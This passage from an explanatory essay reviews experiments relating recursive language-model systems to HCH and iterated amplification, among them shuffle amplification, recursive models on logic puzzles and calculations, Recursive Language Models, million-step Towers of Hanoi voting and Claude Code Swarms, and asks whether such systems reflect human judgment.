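To find where the item is after 13 shuffles, the program that stands in for the human asks the model, *X*, where it is after six. The program then asks where an item starting from that position would be after six more, and looks up the last shuffle itself. It can work out two or three shuffles without *X*, so *X* learns those first and can then learn four to seven, then eight to 15, and so on. A question about 63 shuffles corresponds to a tree of depth 4.

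Only 7,000 demonstrations from the program were needed on this problem, and the number ranged from 6,000 to 24,000 across the five problems. A second model learned to imitate the program and produced the rest of the training data. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Learning to split a problem therefore took far fewer examples than learning to solve it directly, although amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

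The expected errors also appeared. *X* was always less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. At each further level, the combined system was slightly less accurate than *X* had been one level down, because it needed several correct replies from *X*.

Christiano and colleagues listed another requirement, that the training questions include the subquestions that come up along the way as well as the questions users care about. This was easy to meet in toy problems such as shuffles, because the researchers could arrange it in advance. For a question about two used cars, someone would first have to find out which subquestions Hugh asks.

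### Models that call themselves

The newer systems run a tree of language models each time someone asks a question, instead of training one model to imitate the tree.

Yang and colleagues' recursive model, which reproduced searches in Go, also solved logic puzzles. The goal of each puzzle is to determine whether the variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A node sets one variable and calls a fresh run of the model to determine whether the remaining variables can be set to meet the conditions. If the answer is no, the node tries the opposite value.

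A model with three billion parameters answered 98% of easy puzzles correctly, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, though it had trained on no hard puzzles. The best of four larger models answered 53% of the hard ones correctly, where chance is 50%. The small model's advantage can't all be attributed to recursion, because it had trained on searches worked out step by step, while the larger models were only given the puzzles.

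A later experiment isolates the effect of hiding the rest of the problem. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same calculations. One copy saw everything written so far, and the other saw only the current subproblem. The calculations keep only the last digit of each result. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 6 (the last digit of 16) and adds 1 to get 7.

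| Length of the calculation, relative to the training limit | Correct when the model sees only the subproblem | Correct when it sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

A model that sees everything can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier number that happened to equal the final answer in the training examples. The shortcut fails once the surrounding text changes. A model that sees only the subproblem has to answer it the same way regardless of the larger problem, as a node in weak HCH does by definition.

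The ignorance that kept the reader of page 90 from mentioning Finch is therefore an advantage here, because the answer to a subproblem depends on nothing outside it. But this ignorance doesn't help with new kinds of subproblem. The model's accuracy fell on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were longer than any it had trained on.

### Reading a long text through code

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that uses something close to Ought's pointers. The user's text stays outside the model, as a variable in a Python session. The root model receives only a few facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code that reads parts of the text, divides it up and calls another model on the pieces.

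For the 1,000-page novel, the root could write a short loop that asks a separate run the same question about each page. The replies go into further variables, which the root can search or combine without reading them in full. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than anything the model could write in one go.

Zhang and colleagues varied the maximum depth from 0 to 3. At depth 0, the root can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models. At depths 2 and 3, the models it calls have their own Python sessions. In one test, the system must classify nearly every question in a long list and combine the results. In a harder version, it must compare nearly every pair of questions. The table gives scores out of 100.

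| Setting | GPT-5, single items | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, single items | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Depth clearly helped GPT-5 with pairs. Qwen3-Coder got worse on single items after depth 1, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its trouble with depth to faulty code. It often made syntax errors, and letting the models below it write code too spread the errors further.

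On questions about 1,000 documents, GPT-5 alone scored 0 because the documents didn't fit into its input. With the text kept outside the model, it scored 88.0 at depth 0 and 91.3 at depth 1, so most of the gain came from this change rather than from recursion.

These models are from 2025, and stronger ones may handle depth better. But a tree of real calls can also waste a lot of work. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, long delays and a sharp increase in the amount of text generated.

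The root model determines how to divide the work, and sometimes does so badly. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems with interdependent parts. It solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with code and calls, and 65.6% when also given hints on how to split the problems.

The average doesn't show how sharply scores fell in mathematics and computer science. The mathematics score dropped from 26.0% to 5.6% when the model had to find its own way to split the problems, and rose to 32.0% with the hints. Computer science scores followed the same pattern. This bears on Harth's doubt about HCH, since a node who doesn't yet understand a problem has to decide how to divide it.

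### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided that difficulty by supplying the method themselves. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

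Each run of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, made one move. It received the current position, the previous move and a simple rule. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model returned its move and the new position, and both went to the next run.

Several runs voted on every step, and voting continued until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single run is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes is right with probability

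*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

Suppose a run makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps. Without voting, the chance of finishing the puzzle is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The system also discarded any response that had the wrong format or exceeded 750 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, because runs that went wrong tended to produce long responses. It completed the puzzle without an error.

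The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which wasn't quite true. One step took 18 rounds of voting because the model repeatedly read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. In two samples from that step, it chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so they counted as votes for different answers.

The million steps form a chain that an ordinary program runs, with no calls from one model to another. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a tree on multiplication. The model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other runs voted on the proposals. With a maximum depth of five and enough votes, the system correctly multiplied all the pairs of five-digit numbers it was tested on and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. This is close to truncated weak HCH with a language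 model as Hugh, though schoolbooks already explain how to split up multiplication.

### Agents that talk to one another

Some commercial systems are closer to strong HCH. *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in which a lead agent delegates work to several other agents. These agents work in parallel and coordinate with each other while they research, find bugs and write code. Unlike Hugh's copies, they have specialised roles.

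The table compares all these systems with HCH. The nearest equivalent of *t* in the language-model systems is a limit on how much text a run can read or write, such as the 750 tokens in the Hanoi experiment. In the 2018 experiments, the nearest equivalent was a fixed number of subquestions.

| System | In place of *h* | In place of *ℓ* | Depth | Closer to | Who chose the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
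| Christiano and colleagues | A hand-written program | A few symbols per message | 4 for shuffles, in training only | Weak HCH | The researchers |
| Yang and colleagues, logic puzzles | A fine-tuned language model | A partly solved puzzle, then yes or no | Grows with the search | Weak HCH | The researchers, through worked examples |
| Yang and colleagues, calculations | A small model trained from scratch | An expression, then its value | Up to 10 in training, over 20 in tests | Weak HCH | The researchers, through worked examples |
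| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5 at the root and GPT-5-mini below, or Qwen3-Coder | Text of any length, read through code | 0 to 3 | Weak HCH with pointers to data | The model, sometimes with hints |
| Meyerson and colleagues, Hanoi | GPT-4.1-mini with a written rule | One position and one move | None, since the steps form a chain | Weak HCH | The researchers |
| Meyerson and colleagues, multiplication | GPT-4.1-mini | A smaller problem, then its solution | Up to 5 | Weak HCH | The model |
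| *Claude Code Swarms* | Agents with different roles | Messages between agents | A lead and its team | Strong HCH | The lead agent |

### Right answers and human judgment

The second column contains no human. The experiments show that recursion can make a model more capable, but success at these tasks doesn't show that a system reflects a human's judgment, because nobody compared its answers with what a particular person would conclude after consulting it.

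Most of the tasks also leave little room for judgment. For example, everyone who understands the Towers of Hanoi agrees on the next move. Comparing two transit systems does require judgment, because someone has to decide how much disruption a faster service is worth. Christiano and colleagues hoped that *X* would learn such values from the way the human combined the replies, but if a language model combines them instead, the values come from the model.

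A correct answer can come from bad reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' Go experiment, the model that wrote its whole search as one text gave the right result for 96.9% of positions, but only 81.6% when the researchers also required every move and conclusion in the search to be valid. The recursive model's score fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%, so splitting the work made the reasoning more reliable as well as easier to check. This check was possible only because an exact program could verify every step.

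Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny tasks could make AI systems safer, because each run gets little information, has little influence and is easy to audit. That may limit the harm any one run can do, but it doesn't determine whose aims the whole system serves. In their experiment, that depended on the people who wrote the rule.

A direct test would need a question like the one about the two used cars. A particular person would consult the system for as long as he liked and reach a conclusion. The researchers would then check whether the system, when asked the same question, had predicted that conclusion.
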